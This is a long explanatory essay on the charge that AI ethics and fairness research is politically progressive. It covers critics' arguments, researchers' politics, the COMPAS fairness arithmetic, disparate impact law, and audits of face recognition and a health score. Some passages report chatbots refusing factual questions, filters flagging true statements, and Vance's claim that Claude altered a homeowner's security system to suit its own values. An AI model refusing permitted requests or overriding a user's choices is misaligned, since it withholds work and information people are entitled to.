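# Is the AI ethics and fairness field politically progressive, and does that bias it?

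## The charge, the reply and the four claims to test

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms AI systems do to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour abuse. Its practitioners work in universities, non-profit institutes and technology companies. In the 2020s the field became a political target in the United States. Critics on the right, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance, see progressive politics and censorship in the field's work or in the products of companies that employ its researchers. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and others in the field answer that they study documented harm.

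The dispute covers several kinds of work. Algorithmic fairness is the part of AI ethics that defines and measures how fairly automated decisions treat groups or individuals. A typical question is whether a lender's model rejects creditworthy black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones. Trust and safety teams at technology companies set and enforce rules on what users may post or what a chatbot may say. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, and some worry mainly about catastrophe, up to human extinction.

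Critics often treat all of this as one enterprise. In an October 2023 manifesto, Andreessen blamed bad ideas for a decades-long "demoralization campaign" against technology. His list, which appears in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" alongside "sustainability" and "de-growth". In the Washington Examiner's *Machine politics*, the conservative writer Graham Hillard attributed both fairness rules in lending and ChatGPT's refusals to a single "Ethical AI" movement, and expected it to move on to the crash settings of driverless cars. Grouping these activities together matters because a good argument against deleting posts is not an argument against checking a credit model's error rates.

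### Andreessen's argument

The fullest statement of the charge is Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023 by a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. The relevant part addresses the fear that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation.

Andreessen starts by saying that people who feared extinction used to call their subject "AI safety", and that people worried about social "harms" then partly took over the movement under the name "AI alignment". That is an odd use of the term, since much of the worry about extinction is found within alignment research. But it lets him ask a fair question: if AI is to match human values, whose values are they?

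He bases his answer on a comparison with social media, whose moderation fights he watched closely as a member of Facebook's board. He says governments and activists pressed the platforms to suppress more and more content, and that the same demands are now moving to AI. He calls "algorithmic bias" the "mathematical counterpart" of hate speech. He also concedes that no country has absolute free speech and that nearly every society forbids child pornography and incitement to violence, so any platform will have some restrictions. His admirers tend to leave out this concession.

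Andreessen then argues that restrictions lead to a slippery slope, which he says is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". In his account, once a company has a framework for removing even the worst material, agencies, pressure groups and other organisations press it to extend the framework to whatever speech they find threatening. He adds that the people who favour the restrictions come from a "very narrow slice of the global population", the American coastal elite, and that most of the world does not share their ideology. He considers the stakes higher than they were for social media because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

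The slippery slope argument is a prediction about how institutions will behave, and the evidence for it is Andreessen's reading of one decade on the social platforms. Fortune (2023) pointed out that he gave no specific example of AI censorship going too far. The same article noted that Twitter under Elon Musk had already reversed many of its moderation decisions, which is a counterexample to the claim that the slope is inevitable. The argument is weaker still when it equates algorithmic bias with hate speech. When a model wrongly rejects loan applicants, the error is not speech, and correcting it silences nobody. The argument does have force for chatbots, because their developers must decide what the chatbot will say on contested questions and have usually done so in private.

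By December 2024 Andreessen was making a harsher claim, telling the journalist Bari Weiss in an interview reported by UnHerd (2024) that AI companies "were born woke" and that the censorship was "100% intentional". He said they had learned from social media and decided to build the censorship machine at the start instead of over a decade. His evidence was that large teams write the policies and encode them into the systems, that most of the staff agree with them, and that Google's Gemini had drawn a black George Washington. According to the campaign group MRC Free Speech America (2024), he also said that many social media censors had moved to AI and that names like "trust and safety" disguised what they did.

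In the 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that outside pressure pushed companies down a slippery slope, whereas in 2024 he argued that what they did was "intentional". Nobody disputes that AI companies write policies, and OpenAI had published a description of its content filter by 2022. To support the word "intentional", Andreessen would need to show that the policies lean one way and that the people who drafted them wanted them to. The Gemini picture doesn't settle this, because someone at Google chose to have the model vary the people in its images, but it is much less likely that someone chose a black George Washington.

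### What Hanania says, and what others say with his ideas

Richard Hanania, a political scientist and columnist, often appears in lists of people who accuse AI of progressive bias, though his own record is more mixed. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he asked it whether black people commit more crime than white people. According to the Washington Examiner, it replied that crime is "a complex issue" that people should not reduce to stereotypes. The complaint has some substance, because official statistics answer the question, whatever one then says about policing and poverty. A chatbot that holds back those statistics is withholding information, not just avoiding an insult.

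Yet Hanania found ChatGPT's arrival important mainly because it made him realise that many smart people "think we're all doomed before long", and political bias mattered less to him (Hanania, 2022, *Links and Best of Twitter, 12/9*). He later examined that fear in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, where he assigned admittedly invented probabilities to eight counterarguments and estimated a chance of about 4 per cent that AI is an existential risk that people can do something about. He makes no charge of political bias there, and even applauds the worried researchers, so long as they look for technical fixes and do not lobby for government control of the industry.

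Hanania is best known for the thesis of his book *The Origins of Woke* (2023), which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* summarizes as the claim that the culture of wokeness "is downstream of civil rights law". In a response that the blog's author, Scott Alexander, reprinted, Hanania said that ideas such as disparate impact had been part of American life for decades before the 2010s. Under that doctrine, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it falls disproportionately on a protected group.

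Others have applied this argument to AI, including the writer Brian Chau in UnHerd (2022), who used Hanania's crime question as his example. OpenAI's filter gave each text a score between 0 and 1 for categories such as hate and violence, and flagged any text that passed a threshold. Its developers had written training examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", which they labelled hateful when the subject was a demographic group and safe when it was an object. Chau objected that surveys do find differences between groups in traits like selfishness, so the filter would probably flag true statements. He looked up the developers, found no overt partisans, and blamed the law instead. He cited another paper with an OpenAI author, which recommended the "protected classes" of discrimination law as a starting point for thinking about bias, and wrote that this followed "Hanania's model".

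Chau applies the argument about civil rights law to AI. Hanania does not bring up civil rights law in his essay on AI doom or his April 2026 article on AI and politics. Two related arguments also come from people other than Hanania. The American Conservative attacks state and city laws, such as New York City's requirement of an annual bias audit for hiring tools, for extending disparate impact to AI. Hillard argues that average credit scores and default rates differ between racial groups, that a lending model is doing its job when it picks up such patterns, and that demanding fairness means telling it to ignore facts.

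Hanania's latest view is close to the opposite of "born woke". Hanania (2026) argues that social media was populist and that AI is technocratic, because models learn from nearly all human writing, with a tilt towards sources that elites find credible. He thinks this tilt is mostly good. He says attempts to force a political line on a model backfire, and cites Gemini's pictures on one side and Musk's "anti-woke" Grok on the other. He also cites a preprint by the economist Thomas Renault and co-authors on about 1.67 million fact-checking requests made on X to the chatbots Grok and Perplexity. The bots judged Republicans untruthful more often than Democrats, and Hanania infers that Republicans are in fact less truthful. The bots' verdicts alone are not enough to support that inference. But whether it is correct matters for any test of chatbot bias, because unequal treatment of two parties is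 evidence of bias only if the parties were equally accurate.

### From company consensus to partisan target

AI ethics was not very controversial in 2016. That September Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI to promote good practice, and in 2018 Google promised in its AI principles to avoid unfair bias. The Washington Examiner cites a count of 939 works from 2003 to 2020 with AI and ethics in their titles, 85 per cent of them from the last three years, compared with 12 from 1985 to 2002. The consensus first broke from inside, when Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in December 2020 in a dispute over a critical paper. She said that Google had fired her, and Google said that she had resigned. The attack from the right began with ChatGPT. In December 2022 Musk wrote that training AI to be "woke", by which he meant to lie, was deadly,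 and in March 2023 he founded xAI to counter what he called the "political correctness" of other models, according to DEV Community. In July 2025 the government issued an executive order on "woke AI", which legal scholars and researchers criticised within days in *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025). That October David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", accused the AI company Anthropic of making "woke AI" and trying to impose it through regulatory capture, according to 404 Media. Anthropic responded by advertising its neutrality, and Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company had published a method for measuring political bias, with results that favoured its own model. The government had still blacklisted Anthropic's Claude by March 2026. In *The Pentagon's 'woke AI' problem*, Wirtschafter (2026) objected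 that this removed a model that had made real progress towards the neutrality the administration wanted.

Sacks's attack shows how far the fields have merged. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had written an essay on the catastrophic risks of very powerful AI, and Sacks responded with an accusation of wokeness.

Vance gave the charge its broadest form on 1 December 2026, at Samford University in Alabama. He said that, with the "possible exception" of Musk, the creators of virtually every powerful model are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) also reports his prediction that "without accountability" these people will embed their worldview in every search and every chat. His one example was Claude, which he said had rewritten a homeowner's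 security system so that it could not report an intruder's race or gender. Semblen's *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*, a digest of the press coverage, found no further detail in any outlet, so it is hard to know what happened or why. Vance wants Congress to legislate free-speech protections for the AI era. In *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) replied that Musk, the one man Vance exempted, is the one who has been caught pushing his politics into a model.

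### The reply

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 to do AI research outside the large companies. The paper behind her departure from Google was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with the linguist Emily Bender and others. It is the best place to see how the field answers the charge, although it was written before most of the critics spoke up. *Stochastic Parrots* argues that language models learn from text on the web, and that the people who write most of that text are not a fair sample of humanity. A model trained on it will repeat the views of the over-represented, so leaving the model alone is a decision in their favour. The paper concludes that building contested social definitions into a product is "necessarily political", whether or not the developers choose to keep things as they are.

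Two years later, when prominent technologists called for a pause in AI development because they feared losing control of it, the paper's listed authors replied through DAIR that companies were already causing harm with AI by exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who works at DAIR, expand on this argument in *The AI Con* (2025). They treat "AI" as largely a marketing term, and argue that the hype helps employers and governments replace workers and public services with poor automated substitutes. On their account, the field is about who holds power over whom and has little to do with censorship.

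This reply partly accepts the word "political". Gebru and Bender deny that anybody, including themselves, is neutral. On that point they agree with their opponents more than either side admits. They share Andreessen's question, "whose human values?", and Hillard writes that the crash settings of a driverless car are "inherently political" because they involve value judgments. But if every design embodies somebody's politics, a critic may ask why it should be Gebru's. "We study harm" will not answer him, because people disagree about what counts as harm and how much of it to accept for the sake of accuracy or free speech. The only part of the reply that doesn't depend on shared values is the factual claim that particular systems made particular errors and particular people suffered the consequences.

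Many people who work on existential risk want to stay out of this dispute. Andreessen noticed their frustration and mentioned that some wanted to rename their subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, explained the reasons in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (December 2022). He cared about whether developers can control what a powerful system is trying to do. They will need that control regardless of their values. He feared that if companies used alignment techniques to make chatbots very cautious and inoffensive, the public's irritation would turn into opposition to alignment itself.

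The two camps are more separate in purpose than in practice. Christiano helped to develop training on human feedback, which companies use in post-training. This is the stage after a language model has learned from bulk text, when human ratings and written rules shape how it answers. The method can teach a model to follow instructions or to avoid a touchy subject. Even so, relations between the camps are poor. In their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2023) criticised the US Congress for its "alarmist fixation" on "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, while laws on data privacy were overdue. From the other side, *The left is missing out on AI* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) quotes Joshua Achiam, an alignment lead at OpenAI, who says the left has "completely abdicated" its part in the discussion of humanity's long-range future.

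### Four claims

"AI ethics is progressive politics" can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

1. The researchers lean left. Surveys, political donations and their own statements would show this.
2. Their concepts encode progressive aims. Here one has to take the definitions of fairness and ask whether a person with other values could accept them.
3. Their findings are wrong or one-sided. The tests are replication, re-analysis by people who disagree, and a search for the questions nobody asked.
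4. Products that their work has shaped tilt left or suppress speech. This takes measurements of what chatbots say and moderators remove, and also some evidence that the researchers' work is the cause.

Most of the public argument starts from the claim about people and assumes the other claims follow from it. Vance goes from the politics of the makers to the content of "every search, every chat" in two sentences. But suppose a researcher sends employers the same CV under two different names and counts the replies. Her politics don't change the count, and a conservative can repeat the study. Her politics are a good reason to check her work, but they can't show whether it is wrong. They may have more influence on what she chooses to study. A field whose members all lean one way could publish only true findings and still give a lopsided picture if it looked only where it expected to find harm.

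A concept's content doesn't depend on how its users vote. The "protected classes" that Chau found in OpenAI's thinking come from statutes, and a company's lawyers will care about them whatever its engineers believe. It is even harder to infer bias in products from the field's politics, because the people Vance and Andreessen describe are mostly not the people who answer them. Gebru lost her job at one of the companies that make these products, and Bender and Hanna wrote a book against the industry. A chatbot could also lean politically without any influence from AI ethics. UnHerd quotes the researcher David Rozado's guess that ChatGPT's lean comes mostly from training text that over-represents establishment sources. Nor does an absence of partisans rule out bias. Chau found none among the people who wrote OpenAI's filter, but still concluded that it suppressed facts.

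## The researchers' politics and the theory of fairness

Nobody appears to have published a survey of AI ethics researchers' party or ideology. The closest is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, for which Pew surveyed 1,013 AI experts in the United States in 2024. Pew found them through 21 conferences, including the two main academic meetings on AI ethics, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics and Society). Pew's description of them covers gender, race, employment and sector, but not party. Anyone who says the field leans left is therefore inferring it from neighbouring groups. The inference is probably correct, but how far the field leans is guesswork.

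### Surveys and donations

The best figures on the politics of AI researchers in general come from a survey about whether AI systems could have experiences. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 researchers in May 2024 who had published at leading AI conferences or in one journal, and asked them to place themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right). Of the 459 who did so, 69.5 per cent placed themselves below the midpoint and 16.1 per cent above it, compared with 44.3 and 37.3 per cent of US adults. The researchers' lean was mostly mild, and they were less likely than the US public to choose 0 or 1 (13 per cent against 20). Fewer than half of them lived in North America, so "left" may not have meant to them what it means to an American voter. Only 6 per cent of those invited took part, and the sample came from machine learning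 as a whole rather than from fairness research in particular.

University faculty are another proxy, since much of the field works in universities. Shaw and Siddiqi (2026), in *How Politically Diverse Are University Faculty?*, reviewed 24 studies of American faculty for Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes diversity of viewpoint. Nearly all the studies found more liberals than conservatives, but the ratio ranged from 2:1 to 82:1. The most rigorous studies tended to find the smallest imbalances. One of these, a survey of over 20,000 faculty in 2016–17, found that 60 per cent were liberal or far left, 28 per cent "middle of the road" and 12 per cent conservative.

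Faculty politics differ greatly by discipline. In one state's public universities, Democrats made up 39 per cent of the registered voters who taught computer science and technology, compared with 58 per cent of those who taught sociology and anthropology. AI ethics researchers come from both kinds of department, so an average for all faculty could overstate or understate the share of Democrats in the field.

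Unlike surveys, donation records don't depend on people answering questions. *Scientists' political donations reflect polarization in academia* (Kaurov, 2023) describes a study that matched about 100,000 American scientists to public donation records covering 40 years. The vast majority of those who donated gave to Democrats, and by 2022 Republican donors were hard to find even at Christian colleges. However, most people never donate, and those who do are probably more partisan than their colleagues.

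AI Futures' *Political Views of Employees of AI Companies* covers 31 large technology firms with many AI patents. In the 2016 and 2018 election cycles, the typical donor at these firms gave 78 per cent of their donations to Democrats, compared with 59 per cent at other large corporations. Those figures are old, and they include all kinds of employees, from Google's chief executive to its cafeteria staff. Newer records are a weaker measure of party support. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted more than $880,000 in donations from Anthropic employees and more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026, but did not split them by party. The Anthropic employees' favourite candidates were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, two Democrats who wrote state laws on AI safety. Donors who want such laws might choose them regardless of their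 other positions.

Alignment researchers also lean left. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 of them through a post on the forum LessWrong. Around 55 per cent called themselves progressive to some extent, and four people called themselves conservative. So a leftward lean would not distinguish AI ethics from alignment research.

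### Do they want what the public wants?

Comparing how people who build AI and everyone else rank values is more useful than comparing their party affiliations. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans and 175 AI practitioners to pick the five most important of twelve values. The public favoured safety, privacy and performance, while practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did. When a scenario set fairness against performance, the public split almost evenly and practitioners leaned further towards fairness.

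Politics explains part of this. Some 52 per cent of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, against 26 per cent of the public, and liberals in general were 15.5 per cent more likely than conservatives to put fairness ahead of performance. Respondents who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to do so, which surprised the researchers. But the researchers estimate that the liberal lean accounts for only about 27 per cent of the difference between practitioners and the public on fairness. Practitioners also rated most of the values, including fairness, as less important than the public did when they judged particular uses such as bank loans, which is some evidence against the view that the profession is crusading for those values. The sample is weak, since 156 of the 175 practitioners answered a call on Twitter, and it covers people who work on AI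 of any kind. But the study appeared at FAccT, so the fairness field has at least published evidence that AI practitioners' priorities differ from the public's.

Voters in both parties are concerned about biased AI systems. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, who read arguments for and against each proposal before answering. In the survey, 84 per cent of Republicans and 81 per cent of Democrats supported having the government test AI that makes decisions about people's lives before anyone may use it. The test would check for security holes and breaches of regulations as well as bias, so some Republicans may have supported it for reasons other than bias. The parties differed more in a May 2026 poll that asked only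 about discrimination. The poll, by The Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition that campaigns for rules against such discrimination, found that 82 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans wanted to prevent uses of AI that would discriminate by income, race or gender.

Two-thirds of Republicans is still a large majority, but it is easy to oppose discrimination in general, and voters will understand the word "discriminate" differently. Some will take it to mean treating a person differently because of race, which lawyers call disparate treatment. Others will include any system that produces worse results for one group. The theory of algorithmic fairness exists largely because a system can meet one of these standards and violate the other.

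### Why one score cannot satisfy every measure

Suppose a court uses a score to flag defendants who are likely to reoffend, and 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B will reoffend. The score seems even-handed because, in each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags will reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of those who will.

Among 1,000 people from group A, 500 will reoffend, and the score flags 300 of them. Those 300 must be 60 per cent of everyone flagged, so the score flags 500 people in all, including 200 who would not have reoffended. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags. Here it is 200 of the 500 people who would not have reoffended, or 40 per cent.

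Of 1,000 people in group B, 300 will reoffend, and the score catches 180 of them. For 60 per cent of its flags to be correct, it must flag 300 people, 120 of them wrongly. Those 120 are about 17 per cent of the 700 people who would not reoffend. A person who would not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B, even though nobody has skewed the score.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the general rule in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

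false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score flags. If v and c are the same for two groups, the false positive rates can match only if p also matches or the score never flags anyone wrongly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result in 2016. Better engineering can shrink the conflict by reducing errors, but cannot remove it while any errors remain.

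Both papers grew out of the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In *Machine Bias* (2016), reporters at the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. COMPAS had given medium or high risk ratings to 44.9 per cent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, but to only 23.5 per cent of the white ones. ProPublica called the software biased against black people. Northpointe replied that a given rating meant much the same for both races, since 63 per cent of the black defendants and 59 per cent of the white defendants rated medium or high risk went on to reoffend.

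| | Group A | Group B | COMPAS, black defendants | COMPAS, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 50% | 30% | 51% | 39% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 60% | 60% | 63% | 59% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

Both sides had their numbers right but were answering different questions. With reoffending rates of 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, no imperfect score could have satisfied both sides completely. The formula also allows a rough estimate of how much of ProPublica's gap was unavoidable. If COMPAS had been equally accurate for both races, with 61 per cent of flagged people reoffending and 62 per cent of reoffenders flagged, the false positive rates would still have been about 42 and 26 per cent. So roughly three-quarters of the 21-point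 gap follows from the different reoffending rates, and the rest arises because the score flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones. All these figures count people as reoffending only if the police caught and charged them, which depends on where the police look.

### Is the choice between measures partisan?

The arithmetic doesn't settle which measure to give up, so someone still has to choose. People who care most about protecting the innocent will want equal false positive rates, so that harmless people run the same risk of detention whatever their race. Those who care most about consistency will want a flag to indicate the same level of risk for everyone. Neither preference belongs naturally to one party. Protecting harmless people from wrongful detention, for example, is an old libertarian cause as well as a progressive one.

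Checking a score by race is not exclusively a left-wing practice. The First Step Act, which Donald Trump signed in December 2018, created a risk score for federal prisoners. It requires a review that essentially uses Northpointe's measure, checking whether prisoners with the same classification reoffend at different rates in different demographic groups.

Ordinary people's judgments suggest that liberals and conservatives differ more in how fair they find an algorithm than in what they think makes it unfair. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues asked 329 Americans how fair it would be for a bail algorithm to use each of eight facts about a defendant. On a seven-point scale, fairness ratings rose by about a quarter of a point with each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point from end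 to end. Yet every political group ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge and past offences near the top and race and gender at the bottom. The study covered only inputs, so it doesn't show whether left and right would disagree about error rates.

The division is most likely where fairness conflicts with another goal. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017), Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County records to compare rules that detain the same number of defendants. They estimated that equalising false positive rates between races would raise violent crime by released defendants by about 7 per cent compared with a rule that considered only public safety. A progressive might accept that increase and a conservative might not, much as the liberals and conservatives in Jakesch's survey split over fairness and performance.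 But fairness researchers themselves produced and published this estimate, which one would hardly expect from a field that had settled the answer in advance.

### Disparate impact: preference or protection?

Stefan Padfield, of the conservative National Center for Public Policy Research, argues that the doctrine of disparate impact builds group preferences into code. In the worked example, a developer who wanted to bring group A's false positive rate down to 17 per cent with the same score would have to set a higher risk threshold for flagging people in A than people in B. Two defendants with identical risk could then be treated differently because of their group. In employment, a 1978 federal guideline can create the same pressure. Under it, regulators generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. A software vendor that fears a lawsuit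 has a reason to adjust its model until it meets the four-fifths threshold, even if the original model was picking the best candidates.

Justice Antonin Scalia raised a similar concern in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few black candidates did well, and the Supreme Court ruled for the white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed. In a separate opinion, Scalia wrote that the Court would someday have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

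The civil rights reply begins with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, in North Carolina, had confined black employees to its lowest-paid department. When the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect in July 1965, the company began requiring a high school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for the better jobs. According to the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men and 12 per cent of black men in the state had finished high school. White employees who had joined earlier without diplomas were doing the work well. A unanimous Court, led by a chief justice whom Richard Nixon had appointed, held that such a requirement is unlawful unless it relates to the job, even if the employer meant no harm.

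That "unless" gives employers a defence. An employer whose practice excludes one group more than another can justify it as job-related and a business necessity. The plaintiff can then win only by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's purpose with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Unequal results alone are therefore not illegal. Graham Hillard's lender, whose model finds real differences in default rates, has a defence if the model predicts default and no equally good model would exclude fewer people. Congress wrote the doctrine into the employment statute in a 1991 Act signed by President George H. W. Bush. The same Act forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, which is the most direct form of the preference that Padfield fears.

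A narrower disagreement remains. Suppose a developer tries ten models, finds that two predict equally well, and picks the one that rejects fewer black applicants. Every applicant then faces the same rule, but race influenced the choice of rule. A civil rights lawyer would say that the developer has removed a needless barrier, whereas Padfield's side would see an indirect racial preference. Both could cite *Ricci*. The argument about preferences is strongest in this kind of case and much weaker against an audit that only counts errors.

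Officials in the Biden administration presented their work on AI as routine enforcement. In April 2023 the heads of four agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued a joint statement that existing law applies to automated systems. Lina Khan, who chaired the trade commission, said there was no AI exemption to the laws on the books. The EEOC's first settlement of this kind supports that description. That August the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 after the EEOC alleged that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The EEOC did not need a theory of disparate impact, because the software had the ages written into it. But in February 2023 Biden had also ordered federal agencies to use AI in a way that "advances equity". That policy goal goes beyond a ban on discrimination,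 and a voter may reasonably oppose it.

Trump reversed course in April 2025 with Executive Order 14281, which describes disparate impact liability as a pressure towards "racial balancing" and tells agencies to deprioritise enforcing it. The EEOC moved to close its pending disparate impact cases by the end of that September, and in December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. (The July 2025 order on "woke AI", Executive Order 14319, concerns language models that the government buys.) An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring their own cases, and states can still enforce their own laws. One group is suing Workday, whose software screens job applicants, and in May 2025 a federal judge let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide. In practice, proving a disparity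 now falls to private plaintiffs and states rather than the federal government, and applicants rejected by a model seldom know enough about it to sue.

In Europe, the same concern is treated as a matter of fundamental rights. EU law has long prohibited indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without a legitimate aim and proportionate means, a test similar in structure to that of *Griggs*. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, on which the Act draws, lists political opinion among the protected grounds. The European Parliament passed the Act by 523 votes to 46, with the main centre-right group in favour. Concern with biased systems is therefore not a left-wing position everywhere, though an American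 conservative may answer that Europe's centre-right is no guide to America's. Treating fairness as a matter of rights does not avoid the COMPAS problem, because the Act does not specify a fairness measure for developers to meet.

### Researchers who reject neutrality

Some researchers would accept the label "political" and see no shame in it. Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued in *Data Science as Political Action* that data scientists take a political position whenever they choose a problem or accept an institution's goals, and that they should openly work for social justice. His later paper, *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), applied this idea to risk scores. He wrote that the conflict between fairness measures looks inescapable because researchers examine one decision in isolation. He would also ask why the groups' reoffending rates differ and whether a high score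 should lead to jail at all. If a high score led to help instead of detention, an unequal false positive rate would do far less damage.

Green's point about bail is sensible, and it amounts to a programme that many conservatives would vote against. Critics who say the field has political aims can fairly quote him, but they can't fairly attribute his aims to everyone who calculates a false positive rate, because Green complains that most of his colleagues treat fairness as a technical property and don't try to change the institutions.

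Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, gave a tutorial in 2018 on 21 definitions of fairness "and their politics", in which he attributed their variety to real differences in values. In a 2022 lecture on the limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination, he argued that the numerical methods, as researchers then used them, did more harm than good because they mostly served to justify the status quo. One of his reasons was that a standard statistical test starts from the assumption that there is no discrimination, so anyone who suspects it has to overturn that assumption, often with data that the suspected company controls.

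*Griggs* shifted part of that burden to the employer once a plaintiff had shown a disparity, and Trump's order is an attempt to shift it back. Two people can accept every figure in the COMPAS table and still disagree about who should have to explain the gap. Someone who mainly distrusts employers and courts will ask those institutions to justify it, while someone who mainly distrusts regulators will first ask for evidence of wrongdoing.

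## Whether the findings on harm hold up

Researchers have to measure a gap, and others have to be able to replicate the measurement, before anyone argues about who should explain it. Critics suspect that the field gets these measurements wrong or publishes only the ones it likes. The field's best-known result is a good test, because Gebru co-wrote the paper that reported it and companies and governments have had years to respond.

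### Face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by skin type on a six-point scale from dermatology. No program misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. For darker-skinned women, the error rates were 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 per cent, according to MIT News. The subjects had posed in steady light, so poor photography is an unlikely explanation.

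In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested newer versions of the programs and found that the error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 per cent at Microsoft, 4.1 per cent at Face++ and 17 per cent at IBM. The improvement suggests that the original errors were real and that the companies could fix them. Amazon's program, which the first study hadn't covered, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women. Amazon correctly objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are. Recognition is the task that matters to the police.

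The best evidence on facial recognition comes from the US government. In December 2019, during Trump's first term, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. Many of them mistook two different people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often with Asian and African American faces as with white ones. Some algorithms from China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were a cause. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank friendly to the industry, replied that the most accurate algorithms showed little or no difference, and the data supported that. The risk therefore depends on which product a police force buys and which settings it uses. In December 2025, Britain's Home Office published tests of software that police used to search custody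 photographs. At one setting, the rate of false matches was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for black people.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shoplifter on a store's video. In a 2024 settlement the city paid him $300,000 and agreed not to arrest people based on a face match alone. By January 2025 the Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after a match, most of them black. These cases establish that those people were harmed, but not how common such harm is, because nobody knows how many searches the police run or how many wrong matches they discard. Officers share the blame, because in several cases they skipped basic checks such as asking for an alibi.

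### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

In October 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two colleagues published *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*. American hospitals used the algorithm, from the company Optum, to pick patients for extra help with complex illnesses. It didn't use race. It predicted each patient's costs for the coming year, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most.

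The researchers had records for 43,539 white and 6,079 black patients at one hospital. Among patients whose score was just high enough to qualify them automatically, the black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than the white ones. Care for black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally ill white patients, because they received less of it, and the algorithm used lower cost as a sign of better health. The researchers estimated that removing the disparity would raise black patients' share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

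Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to test a score that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess illness among black patients, compared with white patients given the same score, by 84 per cent. The company still defended the original score, saying it predicted cost well, as intended, and that hospitals should also rely on doctors' judgment.

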